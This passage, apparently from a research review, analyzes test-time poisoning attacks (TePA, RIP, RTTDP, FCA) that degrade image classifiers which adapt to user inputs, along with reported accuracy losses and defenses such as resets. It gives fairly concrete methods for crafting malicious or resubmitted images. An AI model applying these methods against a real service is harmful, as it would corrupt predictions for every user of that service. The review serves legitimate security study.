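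The size of the step peaks at about 0.224, when the logit is near 1.5 and p is near 82%, so mistakes made with moderate confidence change the model most. The step shrinks to 0.071 at a logit of 4, where p is 98%, and is zero at a logit of 0.

The step reaches other inputs because it changes weights rather than the logit itself. Suppose s = w·x, where w holds the weights and x the features of the malicious input. One step with learning rate η adds η·s·p(1 − p)·x to w, which changes the logit of any other input y by

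η·s·p(1 − p)·(x·y).

For example, with invented values of η = 1, x·x = 1 and x·y = 0.5, an attacker who submits x three times raises its logit from 1 to 1.20, 1.41 and then 1.63. This also raises the logit of y by 0.32. If y's logit was −0.30 and its correct label is B, the model now labels it A, although y has not changed and never shared a batch with x. Real learning rates are much smaller and real networks aren't linear, so an attacker needs more updates.

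The same formula applies to benign inputs. When the model's prediction is correct, each step strengthens it, which is how Tent improves accuracy in ordinary use.

### Test-time poisoning with a surrogate model

Cong and colleagues call their attacks test-time poisoning attacks (TePA). Each attack has three steps and is meant to lower accuracy for everyone. The attacker doesn't have the model's architecture or weights, never sees its predicted labels, and can't choose where the malicious inputs land in the stream.

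1. The attacker trains a surrogate model on similar data. Against ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, for example, the surrogate for attacking Tent and RPL was VGG-11, a different kind of network, and it learned from ImageNet pictures shrunk to CIFAR size. This step requires no queries to the target.
2. The attacker takes ordinary images and changes their pixels, by at most 32/255 each, so that the surrogate does badly on the signal from which the target will learn. To keep the images from working only on the surrogate, the attacker randomly resizes them during the search and accumulates the gradient over successive steps.
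3. The attacker uploads the images through the same interface as everyone else, and the service adapts to them.

The second step differs by method, because each method learns from a different signal and changes a different part of the model.

- **TTT** trains its feature extractor on guessing how far an image has been rotated. The attacker looks for a single perturbation that makes the surrogate guess wrongly at all four angles. The classifier uses the same feature extractor, so bad rotation updates also spoil the classification.
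- **DUA** has no loss to attack, since it only moves its running BN statistics toward each new image. The attacker adds random Gaussian noise to ordinary pictures and needs no surrogate.
- **Tent** lowers entropy by changing γ and β. The attacker takes 200 small steps that raise the entropy of the surrogate's prediction.
- **RPL** also changes γ and β, and the attacker reuses the images made for Tent. Higher entropy generally goes with a lower probability for the pseudo-label, which raises RPL's loss.

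The attack recipe for Tent seems inconsistent with the entropy formula, because an input with exactly even probabilities produces no gradient. A likely explanation is that the images transfer imperfectly. An image that leaves the surrogate undecided will usually lean toward some class on the target, and the update then strengthens that lean. Cong and colleagues judged transfer by whether the malicious images caused larger losses on the target than benign images did, and they did. For TTT, the loss was around 1.5 for malicious images and close to zero for benign ones. Assigning equal probability to the four angles would give a loss of about 1.39.

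### How much accuracy the targets lost

Cong and colleagues measured the damage on 1,000 benign images, either uncorrupted or with severity-5 glass blur, fog or low contrast. They restored the model to its pre-evaluation state after each measurement. For Tent and RPL, each evaluation batch computed its own BN statistics, so any damage must have come through γ and β. The TTT targets used group normalization and had no shared statistics. These experiments therefore isolate the harm that persists in the model much better than an attack within a mixed batch could.

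| Method | Target network | Malicious images | Benign test images | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 100 | Glass blur | 36.9 |
| DUA | ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 10 | Uncorrupted | 34.4 |
| Tent | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 8,000 (40 batches) | Fog | 12.5 |
| Tent | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 8,000 (40 batches) | Low contrast | 15.2 |
| RPL | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 8,000 (40 batches) | Fog | 7.7 |
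| RPL | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 8,000 (40 batches) | Low contrast | 10.1 |

In their abstract, Cong and colleagues report the DUA result, a fall in accuracy from 76.20% to 41.83%. Their introduction attributes it to TTT, but the plot and the starting accuracy are from the DUA model. TTT's accuracy on glass-blurred images was 30.87% after 50 malicious images and 26.97% after 100. On another target network, RPL's accuracy on low-contrast images fell from 81.30% to 68.73%.

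The number of malicious images required ranges from ten against DUA to thousands against Tent. DUA is vulnerable because it gives its earliest images the most weight, so ten malicious images that arrive first supply more than half of the running statistics. TTT takes a gradient step for every image and changes the whole feature extractor, whereas Tent takes one step per batch of 200 and changes only γ and β. The difference between TTT and Tent is much smaller when counted in updates, since 100 images produce 100 updates in TTT and 8,000 images produce only 40 in Tent.

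RPL lost less accuracy than Tent, which is consistent with its design, since its loss function limits the effect of each image. The same limit also reduces the benefit from benign images. After 40 benign batches, RPL reached 84.0% accuracy on fog and Tent reached 85.4%.

### Order of arrival, and recovery

In the experiments above, the target adapted only to malicious images. Cong and colleagues also tried three schedules that mix in benign images from the same distribution as the evaluation images. They ran all three on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10.

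In the uniform schedule, each arriving input is malicious with a fixed probability. After 100 images, TTT's accuracy on uncorrupted images was 93.4% with no malicious inputs, 88.5% when half were malicious and 86.6% when 80% were. Over 40 batches with a 20% malicious share, Tent lost 2.9 points of accuracy on uncorrupted images, 4.9 on fog, 6.6 on glass blur and 11.6 on low contrast. These losses are much smaller than those from an unbroken run of malicious batches, but a 20% share is still about 1,600 malicious images.

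In another schedule, the model first adapts to benign images and then to malicious ones. This warm-up protected TTT only a little, because TTT keeps learning from each new image at the same rate. Adapting to 5,000 benign glass-blurred images raised its accuracy by 8.5 points, but 100 malicious images then lowered it by 22.6 points. With 200 malicious images, the loss was 37.7 points without warm-up and 32.8 points after the 5,000 benign images.

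Accuracy recovers when benign images follow the malicious ones. Cong and colleagues gave a DUA model either 50 or 500 malicious images, followed by 500 benign glass-blurred images. Accuracy on glass blur ended at 66.60% and 66.17%, respectively, which they describe as a return to the normal level. After 20 malicious images and only 100 benign ones, it was 64.47%. Sending the same kinds and numbers of images as in the 66.17% case in the opposite order, with the 500 benign images first, left accuracy at 44.43%.

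This pattern follows from DUA's update rule. Once the weight of a new image has decayed to its floor of 0.5%, each benign image leaves 99.5% of the earlier statistics in place, so about 8% (0.995⁵⁰⁰) remains after 500 benign images. In the test with 20 malicious and 100 benign images, the weights were still above the floor for part of the run, and close to two-fifths of the distortion remained. In running statistics of this kind, the influence of malicious images decays at the same rate as that of benign ones, so the most recent few hundred inputs largely determine the model.

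Cong and colleagues report that all four methods recover in broadly the same way, but the running average can't explain recovery in TTT, Tent or RPL. TTT plausibly recovers because the service rotates each image itself and so knows the correct angle. Benign images therefore supply true labels for the side task, even when most of the classifications are wrong. Tent and RPL have no such labels. They recover by strengthening predictions that are still right, so recovery should become harder as right predictions become rarer.

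Cong and colleagues say that models inevitably recover from their attacks, and they leave attacks that cause irreversible damage for future work. They argue that even a temporary drop in accuracy could cause an accident, which is reasonable for a car that misreads a sign. Their tests favored recovery, because the benign images had the same corruption as the evaluation images and came without interruption.

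### Resubmitting the model's own mistakes

An attacker can also do lasting harm without changing any pixels. *R.I.P* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2024) introduced an attack called Reusing of Incorrect Prediction (RIP), in which the attacker sends ordinary labeled images, notes which ones the service gets wrong, and sends those again.

They arrived at it using a simple model in which inputs are single numbers from two bell-shaped distributions, one centered at −1 and the other at 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. The best classifier puts its boundary halfway between them, at 0.5. About 7% of inputs from the lower class fall above the boundary and are mislabeled. The classifier adapts to its own pseudo-labels, as a TTA method does, and can add a little random noise to each input before learning from it. The noise represents data augmentation, the random cropping, recoloring and flipping that many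 recent TTA methods apply to images.

Suppose the attacker picks the lower class as the victim and submits only members of that class that the model mislabels. Each round of adaptation then works as follows.

1. A point at 0.6 belongs to the lower class, but the model labels it as upper.
2. Augmentation scatters copies around 0.6. With noise of standard deviation 0.2, about 31% of them land below 0.5, in territory that the model has so far assigned to the lower class.
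3. The model learns to give those copies the pseudo-label "upper", and the boundary moves down to include them.
4. The lower boundary mislabels more of the lower class, and this gives the attacker more points to submit.

If the boundary moves from 0.5 to 0, the model's error rate on the victim class rises from 7% to 16%. The process reinforces itself and can end in what Hoang and colleagues call model collapse, in which the model stops predicting one or more classes that still occur in the data. In their simulation, which ran for 120 steps with 1,000 points, the model collapsed when the attacker submitted only misclassified points and augmentation was on. With augmentation off, the boundary shifted but the model did not collapse completely, and with ordinary sampling it did not collapse at all.

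Turned into an attack on image classifiers, the procedure needs very little. The attacker does not need to know the architecture, the weights, the training data, the TTA method or other users' inputs. What they do need is a set of labeled images that the model often gets wrong, and the label that the service returns for each. The images are unmodified, so a detector trained to spot adversarial perturbations would have nothing to find. (A service could still notice the same pictures arriving again and again.)

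Hoang and colleagues present RIP as the first black-box attack on TTA and list TePA as white-box, but in Cong and colleagues' own account of TePA, the attacker never has the target's weights. Unlike TePA, RIP requires neither knowledge of the TTA method nor data similar to the training set. It does need the predicted labels, which the TePA attacker never uses.

### What RIP did to seven methods

The experiments ran for 500 rounds with batches of 64 images corrupted by impulse noise, which scatters extreme pixel values over a picture. Hoang and colleagues repeated each attack ten times with different victim classes. They computed the error for each class every 25 steps and averaged it over classes, steps and trials. Four of the methods, PeTTA, RoTTA, TRIBE and RMT, are newer designs that also train on augmented images. The table gives the average error in percent, without and with the attack.

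| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model, no adaptation | 72.9 | 39.4 | 81.6 |
| PeTTA | 33.9 → 47.0 | 36.3 → 46.2 | 74.4 → 81.7 |
| RoTTA | 44.9 → 58.7 | 37.5 → 53.5 | 81.1 → 82.4 |
| ROID | 28.4 → 37.2 | 28.9 → 47.3 | 70.6 → 75.4 |
| TRIBE | 45.4 → 55.0 | 36.1 → 56.9 | 77.4 → 79.8 |
| CoTTA | 31.1 → 34.2 | 42.6 → 43.8 | 75.2 → 75.9 |
| RMT | 28.7 → 35.0 | 33.7 → 41.6 | 71.8 → 75.0 |
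| EATA | 29.5 → 34.9 | 29.3 → 42.5 | 75.7 → 75.7 |

Whether adaptation is still worthwhile under attack depends on the benchmark. On CIFAR-10-C, every attacked method still had a much lower error than the source model, which does very badly on impulse noise. On CIFAR-100-C, every attacked method was worse than the source model, although CoTTA was worse even without an attack. On ImageNet-C, the attack raised error only slightly for most methods.

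The CIFAR-100-C results also show that an attack aimed at one class harmed many others. Misclassifying every image from one of the hundred classes would raise the average error by at most one point, but the error rose by 8 to 21 points for every method except CoTTA.

Hoang and colleagues describe CoTTA and EATA, two of the earliest methods tested, as the most resilient. The table supports this for CoTTA. EATA held up on ImageNet-C, but its error on CIFAR-100-C rose by 13 points, more than PeTTA's or RMT's. EATA is the only method in the group that does not train on augmented images, so augmentation can't be the whole cause. This is consistent with the entropy example, where resubmitting a misclassified input strengthens the mistake without augmentation.

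Hoang and colleagues built a basic method similar to CoTTA and changed one component at a time on CIFAR-10-C to separate the causes of the vulnerability. Losses computed on augmented images were more vulnerable than losses computed on the original ones, and stronger augmentation made the damage worse. Many of these methods keep two copies of the model, a student that learns quickly and a teacher whose weights are an exponential moving average (EMA) of the student's. Pseudo-labels from the teacher, which CoTTA uses, gave better protection than pseudo-labels from the student.

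The EMA update is θₜ = αθₜ₋₁ + (1 − α)θ′ₜ, where θ is the teacher's weights and θ′ the student's. A larger α makes the teacher change more slowly, and Hoang and colleagues found that this reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. With their default α of 0.99, the original weights make up 0.99ᵏ of the average after k steps. That share is 37% after 100 steps and under 1% after 500, so a long enough attack can overcome the protection that averaging provides.

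The attack raised the basic method's error in a similar way when impulse noise was replaced with snow, motion blur, low contrast or heavy JPEG compression. The error also rose at every batch size from 8 to 256, with little further increase above 64.

### The same effect without an attacker

Hoang and colleagues point out that ordinary users could trigger this failure by accident, since the submitted images are not malicious. Someone who gets a wrong answer may try the same photograph again. A fixed camera may send almost the same difficult scene hundreds of times, and software may retry inputs that the service handled badly. In each case the service learns from a disproportionate number of inputs that it gets wrong.

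How often this happens in practice is unknown. The experiments used an attacker who had the true labels and selected only wrong predictions from one class, whereas real users would mix their repeats with many other inputs. Unusual inputs don't always cause unintended harm either. When Cong and colleagues adapted models to one kind of corruption and tested them on another, accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell. The malicious images lowered accuracy every time, and by more than the corrupted images did.

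### Do intermittent access and resets defeat these attacks?

Su and colleagues object that in evaluations like TePA's, the attacker corrupts the model before ordinary adaptation starts, and that a real attacker would control only part of the traffic. This criticism applies to the largest TePA results, which came from unbroken runs of malicious images. It also applies to RIP. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that their attacker has to occupy the stream for a long time, and 500 batches of 64 amount to up to 32,000 submissions.

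Partial access weakens the attacks but does not stop all of them. In the uniform schedule, a 20% malicious share raised Tent's error by 3 to 12 points. When Su and colleagues ran their version of TePA on CIFAR-10-C, Tent's error rose from a little under 20% to 34% with malicious batches spread evenly through the stream, and to 40% with the batches packed into a short stretch. An attacker with occasional access therefore does more damage to a method that adapts as freely as Tent by sending the malicious batches close together. Both patterns raised the error of CoTTA and ROID by less than three points.

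The model recovers from a single burst after it receives enough benign images, so the damage lasts longer on a service with less traffic. A service that receives ten images a second would collect 500 benign ones in under a minute. A quiet service might need a day, and every user in that period would get predictions from a damaged model. To keep a busy service inaccurate, the attacker has to keep supplying a substantial share of its inputs. Nguyen and Nguyen argue that a general loss of accuracy has little value for a rational attacker. RIP may suit such an attacker somewhat better, since it lets them choose the class to attack.

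The recovery that Cong and colleagues observed may also fail after a collapse. According to Hoang and colleagues, a collapsed model can't recover by itself, and the only remedy is to restore the source weights. They reason that a model that never predicts a class never produces a pseudo-label for it, so adaptation would not rebuild the class. They did not test this by sending benign images to a collapsed model. Their claim is compatible with the recovery Cong and colleagues observed, because TTT and DUA don't learn from predicted classes and the TePA models, judging by their accuracy, had not lost any class entirely.

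A scheduled reset would remove the damage whether or not the model can recover by itself. Neither group tested its attack against a service with such a schedule, so the effect has to be estimated from how fast the damage builds up. Tent lost 12 to 15 points over 40 malicious batches, and a reset every few batches would probably have prevented most of that loss. RIP's damage also grows over hundreds of steps. However, the attacker could keep the collection of misclassified images through each reset, and the restored source model would misclassify many of them again.

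Resets might even help an attacker against DUA. If the operator also restarts the schedule for weighting new images, the first image after each reset again counts for about 10%, and ten malicious images sent right after a reset would supply more than half of the running statistics.

Frequent resets also lose much of the accuracy that adaptation gains over time. In Cong and colleagues' tests without an attacker, TTT labeled 73.9% of foggy images correctly at the start, 75.2% after adapting to 50 benign images and 81.9% after 1,000. An operator who reset the model every 50 images would have kept about one percentage point of that eight-point gain.

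## Attacks without live weights, other users' inputs or true labels

Few attackers could get everything DIA needs, including the live weights, a view of the batch and, for indiscriminate attacks, the true labels. Few could sustain the unbroken runs of malicious images that caused most of TePA's damage. Two papers at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) dropped different requirements. Su and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot see the current weights or other users' inputs, or attack before adaptation starts. *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Label-Free Test-Time Adaptation* (Rifat, Ashdown and colleagues, 2025) gives the attacker the weights and those inputs but not the labels.

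### Criteria for a realistic attack

Su and colleagues argue that earlier evaluations may have exaggerated the risk, and they propose a setting called Realistic Test-Time Data Poisoning (RTTDP), which limits the attacker to what an outsider could plausibly do. The attacker has only grey-box knowledge and cannot see other users' inputs. The attack must take place while the service is adapting, and malicious inputs can make up only part of the traffic. Every image the attacker submits, even an unaltered one, counts against a budget, because a flood of queries from one user could alert the operator.

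These conditions rule out many of the usual black-box attacks on fixed classifiers, in which the attacker submits slight variants of an image and estimates a gradient from how the answers change. An adapting model changes with every query, so the estimated gradient would be that of an earlier version of the model.

The RTTDP attacker still has considerable power. In the main experiments, half of all images are malicious, and each pixel may change by up to 0.3 of the brightness range (about 77/255). This is nearly ten times the 8/255 at which DIA's altered images were almost impossible to tell from the originals. Su and colleagues respond that heavy corruption makes the added noise less noticeable. The attacker also knows the true labels of their own images, which is easy if the images come from a public labeled dataset, and receives the model's probability for every class, not just its top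 label.

### A surrogate that keeps up with the target

TePA trains its surrogate once, in advance, but the target's weights change with every batch. The RTTDP attacker instead starts with a copy of the source model and updates it throughout the attack.

1. The attacker takes a set of their own labeled images and searches for harmful changes to them with 40 steps of projected gradient descent on the surrogate.
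2. The attacker submits the altered images. The service adapts to them and returns its probabilities.
3. The attacker trains the surrogate for ten gradient steps to reproduce those probabilities, and then uses it to craft the next set.

If p is the target's prediction for an image and q the surrogate's, the third step lowers

½ [KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p)], where KL(p‖q) = Σ p(c) log(p(c)/q(c)).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two predictions agree and grows as they differ more. Training on KL(p‖q) alone worked about as well.

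The third step needs no extra queries, because it reuses the answers to images that the attacker had to submit anyway. The 40 search steps run on the attacker's own machine, so the intermediate versions never reach the service.

### Keeping malicious images close to ordinary ones

DIA's objective measures the damage on other people's images, which the RTTDP attacker can't see. Su and colleagues explain why substituting the attacker's own clean images works badly. The search finds malicious images that spoil the BN statistics for those particular clean images, and most of the effect disappears if the real benign images arrive in a separate batch. The clean images also take up half of the attacker's budget.

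They therefore drop the clean images from the batch and compute the attacker's loss on the malicious images. To make the harm carry over to other people's images, they keep each malicious image close to its clean original inside the network. At each intermediate layer, just before normalization, they fit a Gaussian to the activations at all positions in the image, using the means and covariances across channels. They do the same for the clean original and penalize the KL divergence between the two Gaussians, averaged over layers.

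With one channel and equal variances of 1, this divergence is half the squared difference between the means. In the earlier invented example, the outliers had a mean of 10 and benign activations a mean of 0, which would give a penalty of 50. A mean of 0.5 would give only 0.125. The penalty discourages the extreme activations that an attack through shared statistics relies on. Its weight starts at zero in every layer and grows during the search wherever the difference persists.

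Su and colleagues justify the constraint with an argument from learning theory. If malicious and benign images follow the same distribution, the average loss on one set approximates the average loss on the other, so an attack that succeeds on the first should succeed on the second. This can't fully explain the attack, because if the two sets had the same distribution, the model would misclassify both equally often before adapting to either, and no attack would be needed. The constraint matches only the means and covariances of features in intermediate layers, so an image can have ordinary features there and still get a wrong label.

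The explanation in their appendix fits better. When TTA strengthens a wrong prediction, later images with similar features become more likely to get the same wrong label. In the linear example from the previous section, a step on a malicious input x changes the logit of another input y in proportion to x·y, so malicious images with ordinary features have more influence on ordinary images.

### High entropy and low entropy

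The attacker also has to choose which wrong predictions to cause. TePA's images against Tent raise the entropy of the prediction, but a high-entropy prediction still gives the true class some probability, so the model may end up predicting it. Su and colleagues' Notch High Entropy (NHE) attack avoids this by pushing the prediction toward a target that gives the true class zero probability and every other class an equal share, which is 1/9 each with ten classes.

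An image that hit this target exactly would do no harm, because the entropy gradient is zero there, as it is when all ten classes are equally likely. But if the true class has a probability of 1% and each of the other nine has 11%, an entropy-lowering step with learning rate 1 makes the true class even less likely. It lowers that class's logit by about 0.024 and raises each of the others by about 0.003.

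EATA and other methods that adapt only to confident inputs would discard most such images, so the Balanced Low Entropy (BLE) attack aims for confident mistakes. It also spreads these mistakes over the classes, because if the attacker only maximizes the loss on each image, the model assigns most malicious images to whichever wrong class it already favors. Methods such as EATA and ROID give less weight to inputs from a class that has recently been common, so these images would have little effect.

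To avoid this, the attacker keeps a running average of the probability the model gives each wrong class on images of each true class. The attacker uses these averages to pair each true class with a wrong class, using no wrong class twice, so that the pairs are as probable as possible overall. The loss is −log p(m), where m is the wrong class paired with the image's true class.

Neither search includes the service's weight update, so the attacker can run either one without knowing the TTA method. But the results show that whether NHE or BLE works better depends on the method, so an attacker who doesn't know the method would have to guess or try both.

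### Do malicious and benign images share a batch?

Su and colleagues give two different accounts of whether malicious images share a batch with benign ones, which determines which route their experiments measure. Their problem definition combines malicious and benign images in a single batch, and one of their criteria is that malicious data should fill only part of a batch. In the appendix, however, the uniform schedule spreads whole malicious batches evenly through the stream, and the non-uniform schedule packs them into a short period. For the rerun of TePA, they say they place the malicious data between benign batches. Their final objective also computes the BN statistics on the malicious images alone, which matches the service only if those images arrive in a batch of their own.

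Most of the description therefore suggests that malicious and benign images are in separate batches. If so, a malicious image can't affect a benign one through shared statistics, and the experiments measure only effects that pass through the weights carried over between batches. This would also explain why TeBN, which keeps nothing from one batch to the next, was not tested.

### What RTTDP did to seven methods

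The experiments used corruption severity 5 and let each model adapt continuously across all the corruptions. The table gives the error, in percent, on benign CIFAR-10-C images when malicious batches are spread evenly through the stream. Su and colleagues call this error the attack success rate. TTAC adapts the whole feature extractor so that its features match the source data.

| Method | No attack | DIA, adapted | TePA, adapted | BLE | NHE |
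|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 19.7 | 26.0 | 33.8 | 54.1 | 73.9 |
| RPL | 21.0 | 21.9 | 22.4 | 52.0 | 72.4 |
| EATA | 18.0 | 18.9 | 23.4 | 45.2 | 29.7 |
| TTAC | 17.4 | 18.6 | 17.8 | 34.0 | 18.7 |
| SAR | 18.9 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 26.8 | 24.6 |
| CoTTA | 16.5 | 17.7 | 16.6 | 18.1 | 17.5 |
| ROID | 16.4 | 17.8 | 18.8 | 19.1 | 17.0 |

The source model gets 43.8% of these images wrong without adapting. Tent and RPL did far worse than that under NHE, and EATA did slightly worse under BLE, so users of these methods would have been better off with no adaptation. The error rates of CoTTA and ROID barely changed. CoTTA's highest error under any attack on this schedule was 18.3%, caused by an older method for poisoning training data, not by NHE or BLE. Su and colleagues link this resistance to practices such as averaging the weights over time, which they test separately as defenses.

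As designed, the NHE objective is stronger against Tent and RPL, which learn from every input, and the BLE objective is stronger against EATA, which discards uncertain inputs. Grouping the malicious batches together raised EATA's error under BLE from 45.2% to 51.0% and CoTTA's under NHE from 17.5% to 20.9%. It made little difference to Tent, whose predictions were already close to useless.

Half of all traffic is a lot for one attacker to supply, so the results with smaller shares matter more in practice. NHE raised Tent's error to 39.2% with 10% malicious images and to 62.2% with 20%. Under BLE, EATA's error was 22.2% and 28.3% at those shares, and SAR's was 19.9% and 21.3%, only slightly above its 19% without an attack. Su and colleagues describe both attacks as effective at every share of malicious images, which is true for Tent but overstated for SAR.

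The ranking on CIFAR-100-C was similar. NHE raised Tent's error from 60.3% to 92.1%, where random guessing would give 99%, and SAR's from 31.6% to 56.1%. But Tent's error without an attacker was already worse than the source model's 46.2%, and two of the older attacks reduced it. One of them, Adversarial Poisoning, pushes each image toward the class that follows its true one in the list, and it lowered Tent's error to 33.9%. Its images may have spread their wrong labels evenly over the classes and so slowed Tent's drift toward a few of them. Whatever the reason, an attack's effect on Tent depends partly on how badly Tent does without one.

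### ImageNet-C, and CoTTA's weak spot

On ImageNet-C, the source model's error was 82.1%, and every attacked method's error stayed below that. The table gives benign error under the uniform schedule. MaxCE is the standard evasion attack. It raises the model's loss on the attacker's own images and has no component designed for TTA.

| Method | No attack | DIA, adapted | TePA, adapted | MaxCE | BLE | NHE |
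|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 63.5 | 67.2 | 75.4 | 62.6 | 68.0 | 78.0 |
| SAR | 61.3 | 62.9 | 64.9 | 61.7 | 64.3 | 72.6 |
| CoTTA | 63.0 | 64.1 | 62.8 | 68.8 | 66.4 | 63.8 |
| ROID | 53.4 | 57.0 | 59.8 | 59.9 | 57.1 | 57.7 |

NHE was again the strongest attack on Tent and SAR. Against CoTTA and ROID, MaxCE did more damage than either of the new attacks. When the malicious batches came close together, MaxCE raised CoTTA's error from 62.5% to 72.4%, an increase of almost ten points. So CoTTA's resistance on the CIFAR benchmarks doesn't fully extend to ImageNet-C, and the attack that exposed this was the simplest one in the comparison. (The figure for CoTTA under NHE is uncertain, since Su and colleagues print 63.8% in one table and 66.4% in another.)

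### How much the surrogate is worth

Su and colleagues ran the search on three different copies of the model to measure what the attacker loses without the live weights. The table shows the resulting benign error on CIFAR-10-C with the feature constraint in place.

| Copy on which the attacker runs the search | Tent, NHE | EATA, BLE | SAR, BLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model, never updated | 37.3 | 23.3 | 21.9 |
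| Surrogate trained on the service's answers | 73.9 | 45.2 | 26.8 |
| Live model (white-box) | 73.6 | 52.3 | 27.4 |

The attack using the surrogate is nearly as strong as the white-box attack against Tent and SAR, and has most of its strength against EATA. In this setting, keeping the current weights secret does very little to protect the service if it returns full probabilities.

The feature constraint matters most for BLE. Without it, BLE on the surrogate left both EATA and Tent at 20.2% error, close to their errors with no attack. NHE needs the constraint much less. It raised Tent's error to 72.8% without the constraint, and to 63.0% when the attacker also dropped the surrogate and searched on the source model. An outsider could thus still severely degrade Tent by using a downloaded public model and none of the service's answers, provided that they supply half the traffic.

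Adding the surrogate and the constraint to the older attacks helped only a little. TePA's effect on Tent rose from 33.8% to 38.8% and DIA's from 26.0% to 27.0%, while TePA's effect on EATA fell. Most of the gain comes from the choice of objective.

DIA's weak results in these reruns may partly reflect how the attack was adapted. The adapted version searches on the source model, uses half of the attacker's images as stand-ins for benign ones and, on the most likely reading, sends its images in separate batches. Wu and colleagues designed DIA to work through malicious images in the same batch as the victim's, which separate batches prevent. In their own tests with stand-ins, the malicious images stayed in the victim's batch and the attack remained effective.

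### Removing the labels

Rifat and colleagues leave the malicious images in the victims' batch and assume, as in DIA, that an insider supplies the latest weights and a view of that batch. The attacker also knows the TTA method. They argue that even this insider would see only the model's predictions for other people's images, not the true labels, because a service that had the labels would not need the model.

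The objection applies only to DIA's indiscriminate and stealthy versions, since the plain targeted attack needs no true labels.

When Rifat and colleagues gave the indiscriminate attack the model's predicted labels instead of the true ones, it nearly stopped working. With TeBN on CIFAR-10-C, the benign error was 20.0% without an attack, 34.1% under DIA with true labels and 21.0% with predicted labels. They attribute this to noise in the predictions. That seems incomplete, because about 80% of those predictions are correct, and pushing images away from them should still cause many errors. The attack may also undo its own progress if the attacker updates the labels during the search. Once an image flips to a wrong class, the attack treats that class as correct, and the next step pushes the image back.

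### From a risk formula to a loss without labels

Rifat and colleagues build their alternative, the Feature Collapse Attack (FCA), on a standard way to split a classifier's errors. The natural risk is the share of images that the model gets wrong as they are. The boundary risk is the share that it gets right but would get wrong after a small change. Their theorem rewrites the sum of the two as

R = P(F(x) ≠ y) + P(some x̃ within ε of x has F(x̃) ≠ F(x)) · P(y = F(x) | x),

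where F(x) is the predicted class, y the true one and ε the largest change allowed. The first factor of the second term requires no labels, because it compares the model's predictions only with each other. The factor after it can be estimated from the model's confidence.

The last step of the proof replaces the average of a product with the product of two averages, which is valid only if an image's chance of flipping is unrelated to its chance of being right, and usually the two are related. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 images right, and a small change would flip 30 of them, 20 of which it already gets wrong. The true boundary risk is 10%, but the formula gives 0.3 × 0.8, or 24%. The attack itself seems to avoid this error, since its loss weights each image by the model's confidence in it. The formula is better read as a motivation, especially as it describes small changes to the image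 being classified, while here the victims' images stay unaltered and the model changes.

The attack estimates these risks without labels by relying on neural collapse, which Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020. In neural collapse, the features in the last layer before the classifier form a simple pattern once a network has been trained well past the point of fitting its data.

- The features of all images in a class gather around that class's mean.
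- The class means lie at equal distances from the overall mean.
- The classifier's choice comes to match the class whose mean is nearest.

The third property follows from the others with one more assumption. The squared distance from a feature h to a class mean μ is |h|² − 2h·μ + |μ|², with both measured from the overall mean. The first term is the same for every class, and so is the last if the means are equally long. The nearest mean is then the one with the largest h·μ. The classifier makes the same choice if each class's weight vector points along its mean and the bias terms don't matter. *Reliable Neural Collapse Approximation for Open-World Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) uses two measures to check for such patterns in a trained model, one of how widely features spread around their class means and one of how far the means and weight vectors are from being aligned. Lower values mean a fuller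 collapse. The paper treats the pattern as a property of the model on its source data, so an attacker who relies on it with foggy images is assuming that enough of it survives the shift.

### The three losses

The attacker changes some of the images in the batch and measures the effect on the benign ones using cosine distance, which is 0 for vectors that point the same way. Let h be the feature vector of a benign image.

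- The nearest-centroid loss is the distance from h to the mean of all images in the batch with the same predicted class. By the third property, an image far from the mean of its class is more likely to get a wrong label.
- The feature-collapse loss is the distance from h to the mean of the whole batch. The attacker tries to *reduce* it, which pulls features toward the middle, where no class mean is clearly nearest. It also steadies the attack when the class means are unreliable.
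- The feature-scattering loss is the distance between h before and after the service adapts to the batch, multiplied by the model's confidence in its prediction.

The attacker maximizes the first loss minus the second plus the third. The text at one point calls the distance measure cosine similarity, but the signs in the loss make sense only if it is a distance. Like DIA, the attack uses projected gradient descent, with 100 steps and a limit of 8/255 on the change to each pixel. Unlike DIA, it also runs the service's TTA update at each step, because the third loss is computed on the updated model.

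The class means carry little information when classes outnumber images. A batch of 200 contains about two images per class on CIFAR-100-C and none for most classes on ImageNet-C. If only one image in the batch is predicted as a heron, the heron mean is that image's feature vector, and the first loss is zero.

### Results of the Feature Collapse Attack

In the main experiments, 40 of the 200 images in each batch were malicious. The CIFAR tests covered all five severities, and the ImageNet-C tests used severity 3. SoTTA, the only one of the five TTA methods not covered earlier in this report, filters out suspicious inputs and, like SAR, favors flat regions of the loss. The table gives benign error in percent.

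| Benchmark | Method | No attack | DIA, true labels | DIA, predicted labels | FCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | TeBN | 20.0 | 34.1 | 21.0 | 38.9 |
| CIFAR-10-C | Tent | 19.7 | 33.6 | 20.7 | 38.0 |
| CIFAR-10-C | EATA | 23.1 | 36.8 | 24.2 | 40.2 |
| CIFAR-10-C | SAR | 19.7 | 33.5 | 21.0 | 37.3 |
| CIFAR-10-C | SoTTA | 20.3 | 34.4 | 21.0 | 38.4 |
| CIFAR-100-C | TeBN | 51.4 | 64.2 | 52.2 | 64.0 |
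| CIFAR-100-C | Tent | 49.4 | 62.6 | 52.7 | 62.2 |
| ImageNet-C | TeBN | 43.8 | 51.5 | 46.3 | 51.1 |
| ImageNet-C | Tent | 42.3 | 50.7 | 45.1 | 50.6 |

On CIFAR-10-C, FCA beats the version of DIA that has the true labels, and it roughly matches that version on the other two benchmarks. Rifat and colleagues suggest that neural collapse holds less well when there are more classes. The shortage of images per class would have the same effect.

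The increases on CIFAR-10-C are between 17 and 19 points for all five methods. TeBN's increase is as large as the others even though it updates no weights, which is strong evidence that the damage comes through the shared statistics. SoTTA's filter made no difference, and FCA also considerably harmed models that replace the batch mean with a median.

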